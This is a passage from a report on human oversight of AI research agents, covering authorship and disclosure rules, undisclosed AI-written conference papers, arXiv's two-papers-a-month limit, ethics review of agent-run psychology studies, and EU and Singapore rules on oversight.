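An ethics committee is the only body in the table that routinely sees a research plan in advance, but most work by current research agents involves no human participants.

### Authorship and disclosure

Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, several journal papers named it as a co-author. Resnik and colleagues report that most publishers and journals have since banned the practice. They argue that current AI systems can't consent to publication or answer for the work afterwards, as an author must.

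These policies can lead to what Resnik and colleagues call the "no eligible authors" problem. If an agent does nearly everything and a person only reads the paper and suggests small changes, the agent can't be an author and the person hasn't contributed enough to be one. Resnik and colleagues think people should prevent this by contributing substantially from the start and at important decisions. If it is too late for that, a person could audit the data, offer another interpretation or reproduce an experiment. An audit or a repeated experiment is also what a paper from an unsupervised agent most needs, so the work is useful even if the person does it to qualify as an author.

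Wehr and colleagues, whose system ran psychology studies, write that all major scientific publishers require human authorship or a substantive intellectual contribution from human researchers, which excludes papers like theirs. Setting a goal and reading the result would probably not satisfy such a policy. But journals depend on authors to describe their contribution honestly.

Disclosure rules are less settled. Researchers increasingly agree that authors should disclose their use of AI, but disagree about which uses count, how much detail to give and where to put it. Resnik and colleagues want authors who use a research agent to state exactly what it did, such as designing or running experiments, and to give its name, model, version and training data. The statement should be easy to find, for example in the methods section. Few authors could supply the training data, since AI companies seldom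 publish it, but the rest would fit in a few sentences.

They also propose giving each agent a tracking identifier, like the ORCID numbers that identify researchers. If someone found a fault in one agent, readers could look up the other papers it had worked on. The identifier would have to change with each significant update, or it would group papers by systems that behave quite differently.

### Carl and double-blind review

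In 2025, the company Autoscience Institute submitted four papers by its AI system Carl to workshops at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and three were accepted. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that the reviewers did not know an AI system had written the papers, and that people had contributed to them to varying degrees. Review was double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers did not learn each other's names.

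The accepted papers were in a track for "tiny papers", according to AI News (2025). Buntz (2025) reports in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically* that a full-length workshop paper followed, and that the company says people made only minor edits to its citations and formatting. Autoscience contrasts its three acceptances out of four with Sakana AI's one out of three. But short papers are judged by different standards from full ones, so the two rates are weak evidence of which system is better.

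Sakana AI ran its experiment more openly. The conference leadership and workshop organisers cooperated, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved the test, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* reports that reviewers knew some submissions came from AI but not which ones. It was right to tell them, because they were in effect subjects of the experiment.

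Under double-blind review, authors can still disclose that an agent designed and ran the experiments without revealing their own names. The disclosure might prejudice some reviewers, but it would also prompt them to look for faults common in agents' work, such as numbers from the wrong experiment. Reviewers who have only the manuscript would still miss most of these faults. Nihar Shah, one of the researchers who measured how much reviewers miss, therefore wants journals and conferences to audit the logs and code of AI-generated research, Undark reports. Such audits would be a real check, but journals would need many more reviewer hours or automatic auditors good enough to do the first pass.

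### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv is a preprint server, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Its volunteer moderators check whether a paper is suitable, but they don't review it as a journal would. arXiv doesn't accept AI tools as authors, and it requires authors to report significant use of generative AI. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced.

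Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model to arXiv now risk a one-year suspension. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. This standard protects careful authors from false accusations, but it also limits the penalty to people who barely looked at their papers. Software can remove false references before submission, and a real number copied from the wrong experiment leaves no such evidence. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) also raises doubts about whether arXiv's staff could enforce the rule on a large scale.

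On 1 October 2026, arXiv also limited each person to two submissions a month across all fields. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that people could once produce papers only so fast, so moderators had to restrain only the few who far exceeded that practical limit. AI tools have made the limit uncertain. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. Boboris calls the new limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what good practice with AI tools should be.

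Quality was another reason. 闻乐 (2026) reports that arXiv complained of "thin papers", which have a narrow scope, and "salami papers", which split one piece of research across several papers. Submissions in its artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so a careless submission now uses up part of the author's allowance. An older rule still applies that nobody may have more than three submissions in progress.

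With a limit of two submissions a month, one person would need almost seven years to submit the 166 papers that the FARS system produced in under three weeks. But telescoper (2026), a blogger on astronomy and physics, points out that the limit applies to the submitter and not to every author, so members of a large group can take turns submitting.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteer moderators have. She argues that research remains human when people choose the questions and judge the results, even if agents run analyses overnight. The complaint is fair for a careful group that produces three good papers in a month, but the limit applies only to what people post on one website, and its moderators' time is finite. For an overseer, the limit's main weakness is that it reduces the number of papers without requiring anyone to check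 them. Someone can still post two unread papers a month until one contains an obvious sign of AI.

Another preprint server, SocArXiv, which serves the social sciences, restricted submissions by subject instead of by number. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. This eased the pressure on moderators and gave them time to write an AI policy. But a paper's subject is a poor guide to how much supervision it had. The pause would have excluded a paper about language models that a person wrote carefully, but not an unchecked paper about divorce written by an agent.

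### Ethics review of a study that agents ran

Wehr and colleagues obtained approval from the Bellberry Human Research Ethics Committee for the psychology studies their AI system designed. Volunteers took two online tests, which measured how precisely they remembered what they had just seen and how well they could rotate shapes in their minds. They also completed a questionnaire about how vivid their mental images were.

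People chose these tests, which other researchers had already validated, and the ethics approval limited the system to them. The system then formed the hypotheses, wrote a plan in advance, calculated that it needed 288 participants and set the requirements for their age and eyesight. It prepared the recruitment page in about 30 seconds, and a person then launched the study. The recruitment platforms withheld names and other identifying details from the system. In total, 277 people supplied usable data. Payments to participants totaled about $4,500.

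The system produced three papers from this one dataset, but only the first study had been planned around it. For the other two, the system calculated ideal samples of 120 and 566 people, then used the existing data for both. The third study therefore had about half the participants its plan called for, which makes its finding of negligible relationships less secure. Reusing data spares people from taking the tests again. But an agent can think of new questions with very little effort, so an ethics committee that approves its study should ask which later questions the participants' consent covers.

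Human experts read the finished papers and found good statistical work along with errors that a quick reader might miss. One paper gave different numbers of participants in different sections. Another was unclear about whether it had used the planned 70% threshold or a 65% one. The ethics committee could not have caught these errors, because they arose after it gave its approval.

Wehr and colleagues want publishers, funders and learned societies to distinguish "meaningful human accountability", where an identifiable person can answer for the integrity of the work and correct it, from "superficial human attestation", where someone only signs. They argue that human supervision is sometimes worse than the automatic checks inside an AI research system, so a person's name doesn't guarantee quality. They don't offer a test to tell these kinds of sign-off apart. One possibility is to ask the signer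 which files they opened, what they checked and what would have made them refuse to sign. Someone who supervised the work should be able to answer easily.

Agents can also affect ethics review, by drafting the application or helping a committee assess it. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, a January 2026 article, argues that institutions still need guidance on both. It covers the committees that oversee human participants, biological safety and laboratory animals. An AI tool might write a persuasive application that misjudges how dangerous a microbe is, or overlooks the distress that a study could cause trauma survivors. If an agent designs a study, writes the application and helps review it, the committee's approval is no longer an independent check.

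### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes human oversight in unusual detail. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which developers must design so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As appropriate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
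- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and generally to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

These are good requirements for a research agent, but they will rarely apply to one. The Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent built only to run yeast experiments would probably qualify. Using a general-purpose chatbot for research doesn't exempt it, but doesn't make it high-risk either, because research is not one of the high-risk categories, which cover areas such as recruitment, education, law enforcement and the safety of certain products. If a hospital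 used a research agent to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the exemption would no longer apply and the system could count as high-risk.

Article 14 is also not yet in force. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26.

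The EU has also dropped a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to claim compensation for harm involving AI. AIhub describes this and the postponement as a retreat while companies are deploying agents faster. People harmed by an agent's work can still use existing liability law, but they may struggle to prove whose mistake caused the harm. A good audit trail would help them, and would also help a laboratory that had done its job properly.

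### Singapore's guidance on agents

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from Singapore's digital ministry, describes a framework for organisations that build or buy AI agents. The framework asks them to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to define significant points at which a person must approve its actions. It says that humans are ultimately accountable and warns of automation bias.

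The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advises organisations to divide responsibilities among managers, product teams and security staff, and to use contracts to settle what outside companies are responsible for. It also recommends that they audit their human approvals regularly, monitor agents in real time, and log the agents' plans and reasoning so that someone can verify them. The firm says an agent should have only the permissions it needs, with limits on its ability to change databases.

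CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a best-practice guide, so none of this is compulsory. The ministry's examples are commercial, such as updating a customer database or making a payment, so a research team would have to decide for itself which approvals are significant. The advice on contracts is especially useful for a team that rents an agent from one company and laboratory time from another. The contracts can state who keeps the logs, who may stop an experiment, and who pays if the agent orders the wrong experiment.

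### Work that no outside body sees

If a company has an agent improve its advertising models and uses the results without publishing anything, no ethics committee, preprint server or journal will see the work, and the AI Act's high-risk rules will probably not cover it. A university team doing similar research can also work unseen until it submits a paper, which may be months after the agent made any mistakes.

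Even for published work, none of the rules described here sets how many of an agent's decisions a person must review, which files an author must open before signing, or how long a team must keep the logs of an ordinary computer-only study. The older rules on electronic records in regulated laboratories do not address the supervision of agents either.

The organisation running the agent therefore has to fill these gaps itself. Before the first run, it should name the person who can stop the agent and the person who will sign the result, and write down what the signer must check. It should also decide who will handle corrections if the signer leaves, because someone may find an error years after the project ends.
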